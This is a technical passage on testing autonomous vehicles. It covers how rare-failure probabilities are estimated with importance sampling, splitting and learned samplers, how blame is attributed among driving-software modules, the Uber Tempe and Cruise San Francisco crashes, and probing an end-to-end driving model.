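*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) states that an estimate is unbiased only if the sampler can produce every failure that could happen in reality. "Unbiased" means correct on average over many repeated tests, so the estimate from a single test can still be far off. If the sampler produces a person lying down once in 100,000 runs, a test of 900 runs has a 99.1% chance of including no such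 case and giving an estimate ten times too low. In the remaining tests, a single failure with a weight of 0.9 raises the estimate to about 1,000 in a million, which is 100 times too high.

One protection is to draw some of the runs from ordinary traffic. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, first learn roughly where failures occur, then draw a fraction α of the runs from that region and the rest from the nominal distribution, which gives the assumed probability of each starting condition. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α). They use this limit, W, to calculate an upper bound on the failure probability from n runs:

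upper bound = estimate + √(2V ln(2/β) / n) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1))

V is the variance of the results, with each failure counted at its weight and each pass as zero, and β is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. If half of the 900 runs come from ordinary traffic, W is 2. With β at 5%, the last term alone is about 0.019, so the test guarantees only that the car fails in less than about 2% of approaches. Reducing that term to one in a million would take about 17 million runs, more than the 3 million failure-free runs that plain sampling needs for the same bound. For very rare failures, importance sampling can give a precise estimate with few runs, but this kind of guarantee still takes many runs because it also covers failures that the sampler has not found.

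Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound in cases where failures were more common. In one experiment, a simulated car had to avoid hitting the car ahead. Its starting positions would have been safe if it could brake at 8 m/s², but it could brake at only 3 m/s², and about 0.85% of them led to a crash. As the number of runs n grew, the gap between the new bound and the true value shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the bound from plain sampling.

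The gain was smaller for a simulated drone that had to stay within a range of heights. After a million runs, the new bound was 1.38% and the plain one 1.43%, compared with a true failure probability of about 1.37%. The learned failure region missed some failures, but the bound still held because the test also included ordinary runs.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Splitting methods need no artificial distribution of scenarios. They divide the way to a failure into levels, such as progressively lower robustness values, and multiply the probabilities of passing from each level to the next:

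1. Run a batch of ordinary scenarios and find the value that the most dangerous 10% fell below.
2. Copy those runs and vary what happens in them, using changes that keep ordinary events more likely than strange ones.
3. Keep only the new runs that stay below the first value, and find the value that the most dangerous 10% of them fell below.
4. Repeat until the level is a failure, then multiply the fractions.

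If 10% of the runs at each of six levels pass that level, the failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If the runs at every level were independent, estimating this probability with a relative standard error of 10% would require about 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 in all. A real test needs more because copies of the same run resemble each other.

Splitting works when danger builds up gradually, but like the guided searches described earlier, it can miss a detector's failure on one particular shade of grey. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) adds that splitting handles long runs better than many other methods, but varying every run at every stage takes too long in a slow simulator.

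### Samplers that learn from earlier runs

An engineer rarely knows enough about a car's failures to design a good sampler by hand. The cross-entropy method learns one by running a batch of scenarios, selecting the most dangerous few per cent, adjusting the sampler to produce more like them, and repeating. The tester then stops adjusting the sampler and uses it to generate new runs, from which the failure rate is estimated.

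In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used this method to test complete driving systems, including one with an end-to-end network that received camera images. The tested car drove about 2 kilometres of a simulated Californian motorway among five other cars, which were controlled by neural networks trained on recordings of traffic there. The sampler could change the other cars' starting positions, speeds and driving styles. It learned to box in the tested car and to make the cars behind that car 20% faster.

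The learned samplers produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. The table shows the results for the system that relied mainly on lidar. An event counted as dangerous if the time to collision, measured from the car's centre, fell below 0.14 seconds.

| Method | Runs used for the estimate | Dangerous events per million runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1,300,000 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
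| Plain sampling | 100,000 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| Learned sampler | 100,000 | 19.8 | 8.9 |

With the same 100,000 runs, the learned sampler cut the standard error by more than a third, but learning it took another 500,000 runs. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5, so learning a sampler was not worthwhile for this one estimate. It was more worthwhile for the camera system, where learning took only 20,000 runs, and it would also be more worthwhile if the tester could use one sampler for several versions of a car. O'Kelly and colleagues also report a speed-up of 10 to 300 times per processor over real driving, but much of that comes from simulations that run faster than real time.

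Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, achieved much larger gains by changing other cars' normal behaviour only at critical moments. They trained a network to decide when a nearby car should make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, and with what probability. Most moments in traffic hold no information about crashes, and a network that learns from all of them makes little progress. The researchers therefore trained theirs only on moments with a significant risk of a crash in the next second or so, which in one experiment made up 0.7% of the time steps.

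On a simulated two-lane motorway, estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million tests with plain sampling and about 91,000 with the learned traffic, 2,100 times fewer. Crashes occurred in 0.32% of the tests with learned traffic, compared with about 0.000016% in normal traffic, and weighting those crashes reproduced the normal rate.

Feng and colleagues also found that a sampler can cause more crashes and still give a worse estimate. In one variant, they trained the network on traffic that the network itself controlled. Its crash rate rose during training, but the weighted estimate was too low. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed policy.

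The researchers then drove a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They estimated the crash rate to within 30% after about 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while normal traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each. The program that moved the virtual vehicles does not produce camera images, so the result probably reflects Autoware's planning and control more than its perception. The "normal traffic" in these comparisons was also a simulation, built from recorded driving, so the agreement shows that the weights were right but not that the simulated crash rate matches the real one.

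### Sampling the detector's errors

Innes and Ramamoorthy applied importance sampling to the learned component. They trained a perception error model to reproduce how often a camera-based detector missed vehicles in real images, and used it in place of the detector in the CARLA simulator. The tested car drove 15 metres behind another car at 70 kilometres per hour until the car in front braked. They counted a gap below 2 metres as a crash.

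Their sampler varied the chance of detection with the distance between the cars. It learned from ten batches of 100 runs, and another 100 runs were then used for the estimate. They compared it with plain sampling and with a crude sampler that set the chance of detecting the car ahead to one half at every distance. The results for the learned and crude samplers are averages of ten repetitions.

| Sampler | Runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
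|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Crude | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Crude | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Learned | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The crude sampler caused the most crashes, but its estimate was about 33 orders of magnitude below the learned sampler's. It made the detector miss the car ahead even at distances where a miss was harmless. The modelled detector finds 98 to 99.9% of vehicles at those distances, so each such miss cut the run's weight by a factor of 25 to 500, while each detection only about doubled it. The learned sampler left the detector almost unchanged at safe distances and lowered its detection rate only as the cars got close.

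The crude estimate from 100 runs had a standard error of just 18%, so a tester who looked only at that figure would have trusted it. A small standard error means that repeated tests produced similar results, but this can also happen when the tests all miss the same likely failures.

Plain sampling can't be used to check the learned estimate either, because it would take more than 10¹⁴ runs to see a single crash. The estimate also assumes that detections in successive frames are independent once the vehicle's visible properties, such as distance and type, are known. As in the earlier pedestrian examples, a few objects that the detector never detects would add more to the crash probability than all its other misses. If one vehicle in a million were like this, the crash probability would be at least 200 million times the estimate. The sampler cannot generate such a vehicle because the error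 model does not include one.

Later work has extended these methods to longer and more varied runs. Delecki and colleagues (2025) use a neural network that chooses disturbances at each step from the current state of the system. They train it to cover all the known ways of failing rather than only the most likely one. In an example with a balancing pendulum, the network learned to push it over on both sides, while 200 runs with plain sampling produced no failures. Across four simulated systems, they report more accurate estimates than those from plain sampling or earlier importance samplers.

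Another approach reduces the number of runs needed by predicting which scenarios will fail. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) repeatedly fit a statistical model to the finished runs and use it to make these predictions. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, announced for November 2026) covers failure probability estimation alongside falsification, reachability analysis and monitoring during operation.

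### What the number depends on

O'Kelly and colleagues point out that the estimated crash probability is meaningful only if testers can estimate how often different road conditions and driver behaviours occur. The most dangerous behaviour is often the rarest, so recordings contain few examples of it. If the traffic model makes wrong-way drivers ten times too rare, their contribution to the estimated crash rate will be ten times too low, however many runs the tester adds. Testers can check how much the estimate depends on the traffic model without running new simulations, by recalculating the weights of the finished runs under a different model. If a plausible change, such as twice as many people crossing on red, doubles the estimate, a standard error of 10% greatly understates the uncertainty.

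If a simulator wrongly reports a crash in one run out of 100,000, a car that really fails in one run out of a million will appear to fail about 11 times as often as it does. A sampler that looks for crashes may concentrate on the false ones. The tester therefore has to examine the failures that contribute most to the estimate and repeat some of them on a track or in another simulator. The tester also needs to repeat some of the passes, to look for real failures that the simulator missed.

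Test runs made by varying the same recorded scene are not independent. If a tester makes a million runs from 1,000 scenes, and failure depends mainly on something fixed in the scene, such as a confusing road sign, the tester has examined only 1,000 cases. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is then close to 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in a million. The same applies to a fleet that drives the same streets every day. Grouping the results by scene or street shows whether failures cluster, and the tester can then calculate the uncertainty from the number of groups.

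A failure count applies only to the version of the network that was tested. Over the 12.5 years of Kalra and Paddock's example, a developer would probably retrain the car's networks many times, and each retraining could remove some failures and introduce others. Combining the miles and failures from all the versions gives an average failure rate, which may be too high or too low for the latest one.

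Retraining can also make a learned sampler outdated, because the sampler concentrates on situations where the old network failed. Feng and colleagues used their learned traffic on a second driving system without adjusting it, and still needed about 1,000 times fewer tests than plain sampling. That is encouraging for systems with similar weaknesses, but a retrained detector may start to miss people in situations the old one handled well. Before reusing a sampler, a tester can run the new version of the system in a fresh batch of ordinary scenarios and compare its robustness values with the old version's. This may reveal a new weakness before it causes a failure.

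## Finding which module caused a failure

A failure rate measures how often a car crashes. To decide what to change, engineers also need attribution, which means establishing which component or input caused a failure. The module that acted last is often not the cause. In the braking example, if the detector finds the pedestrian too late, the planner also brakes too late, so the planner looks responsible in a log of its commands.

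### Tracing a single failure

An investigation of one simulated failure has seven steps:

1. Reproduce the failure several times.
2. Mark the violation interval, the period in which the robustness value is below zero.
3. Rerun the scenario with one module at a time replaced by a perfect or alternative version. This is component substitution.
4. Repeat these reruns from a point shortly before the failure.
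5. Compare the messages that the modules exchanged in the failed run with those in a similar run that passed.
6. Separate the original fault from the errors it caused in other modules and from attempts to recover.
7. Fix the suspected fault, then check that the failure disappears and that no new ones appear.

Tests need to be repeated because simulator results vary between runs. Suppose a scenario ends in a collision in 60% of runs. If the tester installs perfect perception and the next run passes, that is weak evidence that perception was at fault, because 40% of runs passed before the change. If perfect perception made no difference, five passes in a row would happen only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵).

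The violation interval shows where to start looking, but the cause usually occurs earlier. In run C of the braking example, the detector found the pedestrian 0.4 seconds late. The gap fell below zero about 2.8 seconds into the run, long after the detector had started working correctly.

Restarting the simulation shortly before the failure keeps a replacement module from changing how the car reached that situation. With perfect perception from the start of a one-minute drive, the car might slow down for a cyclist in the first few seconds and reach the crossing after the pedestrian has left. The collision would then disappear because the car arrived later, not because the pedestrian was detected better.

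The restart must still come early enough for the car to react and stop. A car travelling at 15 metres per second is 30 metres from the pedestrian two seconds before impact, and it needs 26.25 metres to react and stop. One second before impact it is 15 metres away, so even a perfect detector could not prevent the collision, and a tester would wrongly conclude that the real detector was not at fault. Trying several restart points avoids this mistake. The simulator also has to restore each module's memory, such as the tracker's record of where objects have been, or the restart will introduce a new error.

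Message logs from a failed run often contain several abnormal outputs. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, sort them into four groups, which would look like this in a pedestrian collision:

- Source fault: the detector misses the pedestrian for ten frames.
- Passed-on error: prediction forecasts an empty road because perception reported nobody.
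- Compensating response: the planner brakes as hard as it can once the pedestrian appears.
- Incidental anomaly: the box around a parked car jumps half a metre, with no effect on the plan.

To find which error caused a failure, the tester can correct each error in turn and see which correction changes the outcome. Timing alone is not enough, because a harmless error, such as a jump in a parked car's bounding box, might occur before the error that caused the failure, such as the detector missing a person.

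A successful substitution shows that a module matters, but not what is wrong inside it. The last step therefore uses a realistic fix, such as a retrained detector, instead of a perfect module. The tester runs the fix on the original scenario, slightly altered versions of it, and scenarios that the old detector handled well.

### Sharing the credit between modules

Developers also want to know how much each module contributes to failures overall. Suppose a tester runs the same 100 scenarios with four versions of a car:

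| Perception | Planner | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 20 |
| Perfect | Real | 8 |
| Real | Perfect | 10 |
| Perfect | Perfect | 2 |

If the tester replaces perception first, collisions fall from 20 to 8, so perception gets credit for preventing 12. Replacing the planner then prevents 6 more. If the tester replaces the planner first, the planner gets credit for 10 and perception for 8. Perception therefore looks twice as important as planning in the first order and slightly less important in the second, even though both orders use the same four test results.

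The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced for dividing a group's winnings among its members, averages over all the orders:

- Perception: (12 + 8) / 2 = 10
- Planning: (6 + 10) / 2 = 8

Together they account for the 18 collisions that disappear when both modules are perfect. The other two have a different cause, such as the controller or a situation that no driver could have handled. For n modules, the credit of module i is:

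credit(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S with i) − v(S))

The sum covers every set S of the other modules, |S| is the number of modules in the set, and v(S) is the number of collisions prevented when the modules in S are perfect. Each added module doubles the number of versions to test. Four modules require 16 versions, so running 100 scenarios three times on each version takes 4,800 runs. At three minutes per run, as in *MoDitector*, the runs take ten days on one simulator.

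The order matters because some collisions could be prevented by replacing either module. For instance, either earlier detection or a more cautious planner might be enough to avoid a collision. If a perfect module never causes a new collision, at least four of the 20 are of this kind. The Shapley value gives each module half the credit for such a collision, but this is a convention for sharing credit and does not mean that each module was physically half responsible.

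An engineer with time to improve only one module should use the original counts instead. Perfect perception would prevent 12 collisions, and a perfect planner would prevent 10. Neither is achievable, so the better choice depends on how much each module can realistically improve.

A difference this small could also be due to chance. If exactly four collisions would disappear with either replacement, then eight would disappear only with perfect perception and six only with a perfect planner. If each of these 14 collisions were equally likely to be in either group, a split at least this uneven would occur 79% of the time. The tester should also compare the results scenario by scenario, because a fall from 20 collisions to 8 could mean that 14 disappeared and two new ones occurred.

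### When a perfect module is a poor substitute

In *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture* (2024), Zhang, Elmahgiubi and colleagues applied substitution to the system their Huawei team used to win a track of the 2023 CARLA driving challenge. They replaced some modules with "privileged" versions that receive true information from the simulator. The table gives averages over 20 routes. The driving score, out of 100, uses the leaderboard formula described earlier, which can reward a car for stopping early.

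| Version | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|
| True objects and tracks | 27.25 | 87% |
| True objects, but only within 32 metres | 7.76 | 76% |
| True objects, but real tracking | 11.84 | 82% |
| As submitted | 1.99 | 39% |
| As submitted, with true signs and traffic lights | 6.17 | 31% |
| As submitted, without map-based corrections | 2.45 | 9% |

The 32-metre limit, which matches the range of the team's lidar-based detector, raised the average number of collisions with vehicles from 1.72 to 3.88 per route, mostly in high-speed braking, turns across traffic, and overtaking in the oncoming lane. Real tracking raised collisions with pedestrians from 0.17 to 1.33, probably because the team had tuned the tracker mainly for vehicles.

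However, these losses are not additive. The range limit lowered the score by 19.5 points and real tracking lowered it by 15.4, a total of 34.9, but the submitted system scored only 25.3 points below the fully privileged one. As in the 100-scenario example, the size of each module's effect depends on what else has already been replaced.

The scoring formula also distorts the attribution of failures to modules. Removing the step that corrects detections with a map raised the score, even though the car got stuck and completed only 9% of the average route. Giving the submitted system the true signs and lights tripled its score, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to fewer red-light and stop-sign violations. But the car also completed less of its route, so part of that gain may come from the formula too. Infractions per kilometre would have been a better basis for comparing the modules.

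They also swapped localisation, which made little difference. The published results for real localisation and real sign detection are identical in every column, so one set may be a copying error.

Even with true objects and tracks, the car scored only 27.25, so prediction, planning and control still caused a large loss. The researchers could not measure how much each contributed by installing a perfect planner, because the challenge did not yet provide an expert driving program. A simulator can supply the true objects, but planning usually has no single correct answer. *MoDitector* used immediate braking as a crude substitute.

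Perfect perception can also mislead testers, because a planner trained on a real detector's output may never have received perfect input. Suppose the real detector's boxes always shake slightly when an object is far away, and the planner has learned to treat perfectly steady boxes as parked cars. With perfect perception, it could mistake a distant moving car for a parked one and pull out in front of it. A tester would see a new collision and might conclude that better perception makes the car less safe.

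The reverse mistake is possible if the simulator reports objects that no sensor could see. A planner that receives the position of a child hidden behind a van will slow down early, and the tester will blame the detector for missing a child it could not have seen. A fairer replacement for the detector reports only visible objects, with the detector's usual delay. The tester can also remove one type of error at a time, for example by correcting the misses but leaving the small position errors in place. If the planner then fails in scenarios it used to pass, it is probably reacting to the unfamiliar input.

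### Separating avoidable failures from unavoidable ones

When no perfect planner exists, a tester can still ask whether some other way of driving would have prevented the collision. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, did this automatically. After each simulated collision, their program went back two seconds, a figure based on human reaction times, and tried up to two remedies:

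1. It searched for better planner settings, making 100 attempts with different values of three settings.
2. If none of them worked, it replaced the planner with a cautious driving policy that considered 30 random actions at each step and chose the one with the lowest estimated risk of a collision.

The other vehicles could react differently in the rerun. In one set of 15,000 runs, the tested car drove straight through a junction while an oncoming car turned across its path, and 153 runs ended in a collision. New settings prevented 75 of these, and the cautious policy prevented another 63. The researchers classified the remaining 15 as unavoidable. In a second set, with a car crossing from the side, 80 of 235 collisions were unavoidable. Some of these happened because another car left its course and drove straight at the tested one.

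One avoidable collision revealed a design weakness in the planner, which responded only to vehicles within a certain angle ahead and narrowed that angle in some situations. When the car in front stopped partway round a corner, the tested car braked, lost track of it, accelerated again and hit it. A wider angle should have prevented this, but Nishiyama and colleagues note that it could also change the tested car's behaviour elsewhere.

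"Unavoidable" here means only that two methods found no way to avoid the collision in two seconds. The simulated cars drove at no more than 2 metres per second and braked at no more than 1 m/s², so they needed the full two seconds to stop from top speed. Restarting earlier or using a better substitute driver could show that some of these collisions were avoidable. The planner in these tests followed hand-written rules, but the same reruns would work with a learned planner, with a retrained version as one of the alternatives.

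### Four tools that automate attribution

Each substitution needs new simulations, and people have to interpret the results, so researchers have tried to automate this work. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) changes the scene and the software's settings until an accident disappears. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) searches recordings for errors without rerunning anything. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) counts errors across chains of neural networks. HINT (Zheng and colleagues) uses language models to trace a failure to a module and then to its source code.

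| Tool | What it needs | What it produces | What its tests left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCAS | A simulator and access to settings | The object that triggered the accident, and a setting that could have prevented it | End-to-end models |
| ACAV | A recording | A list of errors in prediction, planning and control | Perception errors |
| SETA | Many images and distorted copies | A score for each network | Closed-loop driving |
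| HINT | A recording, design documents and source code | One module and a ranked list of suspect code | Perception faults, and failures more than 5 seconds after the fault |

ROCAS first recreates the accident in a simulator. It then searches for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents the accident, such as removing a vehicle or changing its speed. This identifies the object that triggered the accident and provides a similar run with no accident.

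Next, ROCAS compares the messages in the two runs and scores each difference by the fraction of fields that differ, so a message with one of its four fields changed scores 0.25. A tiny change in a field counts as much as a large one, so ROCAS looks for sudden rises in the score above the usual noise. It works backwards from the control module to find the module whose messages changed first, then searches that module's settings for the smallest change that prevents the accident.

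In one case, a research system called LAV stopped suddenly in a roundabout behind a red truck. The braking network had confused the truck with a red traffic light and output a probability of about 0.2 that the car should brake, above the threshold of 0.1. Either removing the truck or raising the threshold prevented the stop.

Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, using LAV and Apollo. ROCAS found a relevant setting for ten types. In the other two, the cars lacked a necessary feature, such as a way to avoid a vehicle approaching from the side. Apollo has 1,114 settings. Narrowing the search to one module removed about 86% of them, and without that step the search found nothing within 12 hours.

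A setting that prevents an accident is not necessarily its cause. In another type of accident, LAV stopped for a traffic light that applied to a different road, and ROCAS prevented this by raising the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. The network still misread the light, and a car with that threshold might ignore red lights that do apply to it. The researchers tested their changes on 200 slightly altered versions of the original runs, and every change raised the success rate. However, altered versions of accidents caused by unnecessary braking may include few situations where the car must brake.

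The **ACAV** tool first discards parts of a recording that are unlikely to matter, such as stretches with no other vehicles nearby. With the chosen settings, it removed 62% of the frames before the accident and kept 94% of the critical ones. For each remaining frame, it compares the car's plan with what the other vehicles did later in the recording. If the plan avoids another vehicle's forecast path but crosses its actual path, the forecast was wrong. If the forecast was right but the plan still led to a collision, the planner was at fault. If the plan was safe but the car did not follow it, ACAV reports a loss of control.

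Sun and colleagues found at least one such error in 103 of 110 accident recordings from Apollo. They counted 264 errors, including 103 losses of control, so ACAV usually gives engineers several possible causes. In another 1,206 recordings from versions of Apollo with deliberate faults, ACAV correctly identified the causal events in 96% of accidents caused by prediction faults and 86% of those caused by planning faults. None of its five error types covers a detector's failure to report a pedestrian.

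In SETA, Chowdhury and D'Souza distort an image, for example by adding fog, and check whether each network's output still agrees with its output on the original. They calculate how often each network was inconsistent in the tests where the whole system failed. If the detector was inconsistent in 40 of 50 failed tests and a classifier in 20, their rates are 0.8 and 0.4, so they assign two-thirds of the blame to the detector and one-third to the classifier.

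The first network that breaks its rule is not necessarily the cause of a failure, because an earlier network may have made a small error that its rule allowed but that misled the next one. This idea was tested on a railway inspection system in which a detector finds signs and signals and passes them to specialised classifiers. In fog, the detector's score was 1.5 times that of the speed-sign classifier.

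The scores measure association, and Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that the scores may not reflect true causes. SETA also counts the system as failing whenever any network is inconsistent, even if the inconsistency would be harmless on a real train. A detector that misses the same person in both clear and foggy images is consistent, so SETA would not flag it.

**HINT**, a July 2026 tool by Zheng and colleagues, marks when the violation occurred and draws the scene from above. A language model then proposes causes and tests each against the recording. It checks whether a module's output follows from its inputs, fits what the later modules did, and makes sense given the map and nearby objects. In a second stage, the tool compares the design documents with the source code to find where the code departs from its purpose.

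A real Apollo bug shows why the second stage is useful. The car stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle although it had room to overtake. The prediction module had wrongly forecast that the other vehicle would get in the way, which made the planner appear too cautious. That module has more than 29,000 lines of code, and the bug was one incorrect condition in a filter that discarded the correct forecast.

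HINT identified the right module for eight of nine real bugs (88.9%), but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to almost 100%. For seven of the nine bugs, the complete process ranked the faulty section of code among the five most likely locations. The tests also included 63 artificial faults in prediction, planning and control, such as reversed conditions and missing safety checks.

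Zheng and colleagues assume that one module is mainly responsible for each failure, but this was not true of most failures that *MoDitector* examined. Their tests also contained no perception faults. If a detector misses people in grey coats, its code may be correct and the problem may lie in its training data. HINT searches for faulty code, so it would miss this problem. Rerunning the failure with correct detections is slower but gives more direct evidence of whether a learned detector caused it.

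### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system and a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined both the technology and the company. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out the causes, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs what the software did.

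| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
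| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so a test that only counted missed objects would have recorded a success. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it stopped predicting her path from her earlier positions, which showed that she was crossing the road. It assumed that an unknown object would stay where it was and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane.

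The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent unnecessary braking after false alarms. When the delay ended, the system still did not brake hard, because it was designed not to do so if that would reduce the force of a collision but not prevent it. Instead, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

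Component substitution would give conflicting answers here. With perfect perception, the software would have classified her as a pedestrian throughout and could have predicted her path from her movement. If the perception module had stayed the same but the prediction module had remembered her earlier positions, the software might also have recognised that she was crossing. This resembles the collisions in the 100-scenario example that replacing either of two modules would prevent.

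The recorded speeds show roughly how early the software needed to react. It could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 45 miles per hour needs about 42 metres to stop. When the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away. A correct forecast at that moment would have left just enough room to stop.

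The car was about 22 metres away 1.2 seconds before impact and could no longer stop in time. Braking immediately within the existing limits would have cut the impact speed only to about 35 miles per hour. Uber later let braking increase four times as fast, and braking immediately at that rate would have cut the impact speed to about 23 miles per hour. Removing the one-second delay alone would therefore have helped much less than removing it and allowing the faster braking.

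After the crash, Uber reran the recorded sensor data on software from September 2018. The company reported that the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This suggests that the combined changes worked, but Uber had changed path prediction, emergency braking and other functions together, so the result doesn't show which change mattered most. Rerunning the data with each change separately would have been more informative.

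NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, rather than any software module, as the probable cause. It attributed this failure to the operator's personal phone, which had been a distraction throughout the trip. The phone was streaming a television show, and the operator looked down from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact. NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

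Uber's practices contributed to the operator's distraction. NTSB found that the company had not properly assessed the risks of its tests, rarely checked on its operators, and did too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars. It had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radars and Uber's used the same frequencies. Arizona's weak oversight and the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly under the influence of drugs, also contributed to the crash.

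An engineer could defensibly record this crash as a "perception error", but that label would suggest an incomplete list of repairs. Uber changed the path prediction and removed the braking delay. It also kept Volvo's safety systems on, restored the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. These last three measures would protect people from undiscovered detector errors.

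### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then started moving again with her trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet, according to Luu's notes on the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors from Exponent's report. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Because of these errors, it drove on instead of making an emergency stop.

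The three errors involve object detection, collision detection and localisation, so the label "perception failure" would cover only part of the problem. The planning software then made the car drive on. If investigators judge a planner only by the information it received, as *MoDitector* does, they might conclude that it was not at fault. But a stricter planning rule could have prevented the dragging despite all three errors. For example, it could have kept the car still after any contact with a person until someone had checked underneath. Such a rule would leave more cars blocking traffic after minor collisions, so the company would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

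The investigator's choice of violation interval also matters here, because the first impact and the dragging were separate failures. Perfect planning after the first impact could have prevented only the dragging. A simulation that ends at the first contact, as Nishiyama and colleagues' did, could not reproduce the dragging. To test for it, the simulator has to keep running after a collision and model a person under the car, whom the usual sensors may not detect.

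On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. One of its stated reasons was that Cruise had not mentioned the dragging when they met the morning after the crash. Many of the company's leaders lost their jobs, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce. Exponent's technical analysis could help engineers correct the car's response to a collision, but the company also needed Quinn Emanuel to examine what its staff had told regulators and the media.

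## Finding the cause inside an end-to-end model

Component substitution depends on a clear boundary between modules, which an end-to-end model may not have. Its image-processing layers pass thousands of numbers to its planning layers. Training determined what those numbers mean, so nobody can write down the correct ones for a pedestrian 22 metres ahead.

Models such as UniAD produce a list of objects and a map as intermediate outputs, but correcting these may not change the plan if the planning layers use other internal values. Yin, Kan and Watzenig (2025) point out in *MAP* that developers rarely check these outputs and often overlook whether the planner uses them.

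### Three questions to ask instead

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied Alpamayo-1.5, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA. The model takes images from four cameras and a record of the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation of what the car should do, then generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds. An unsafe path could have three causes, each with its own test.

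| Question | Name | Test | What to improve if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the model's internal values represent the hazard? | Availability | Probing | The cameras or the image-processing layers |
| Does changing the hazard change the plan enough? | Authority | Matched pairs | The link between the hazard and the plan |
| Could the model generate a safe plan if it received the hazard's position directly? | Sufficiency | Steering the path generator | The path generator |

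A probe is a small classifier that a tester trains on the model's internal values without changing the model. If the probe can distinguish scenes with an obstacle from scenes without one, those values contain information about whether an obstacle is present. Probing requires full access to the model, which none of the end-to-end testers in the survey described earlier reported using.

A matched pair is two runs that are identical except for one factor, here the obstacle. The size of the difference between the two plans matters, as well as whether they differ at all. Suppose the braking car from the earlier examples is travelling at 15 metres per second. On an empty road, an end-to-end model might plan to cover 60 metres in the next four seconds. With a pedestrian 31.25 metres ahead, it should plan to cover at most 26.25 metres. If it plans to cover 50, the plan is 10 metres shorter than on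 the empty road, but the car still hits the pedestrian.

### Alpamayo-1.5 and the stationary obstacle

Cercola and colleagues built scenes in CARLA with a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead in the car's lane, and matching scenes without the obstacle. The model planned six paths per scene. In 144 obstacle scenes at six sites, 58.1% of the planned paths entered the obstacle. At six new sites, 65.0% did.

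A linear probe on the model's internal values separated obstacle scenes from empty ones with an area under the curve of 0.998. This means that, given one random scene of each kind, the probe would score the obstacle scene higher 99.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the model's planned paths still ran into the obstacle in every scene where it was 8 to 12 metres away. At 8 metres, most paths slowed almost to a stop, but too late to avoid it.

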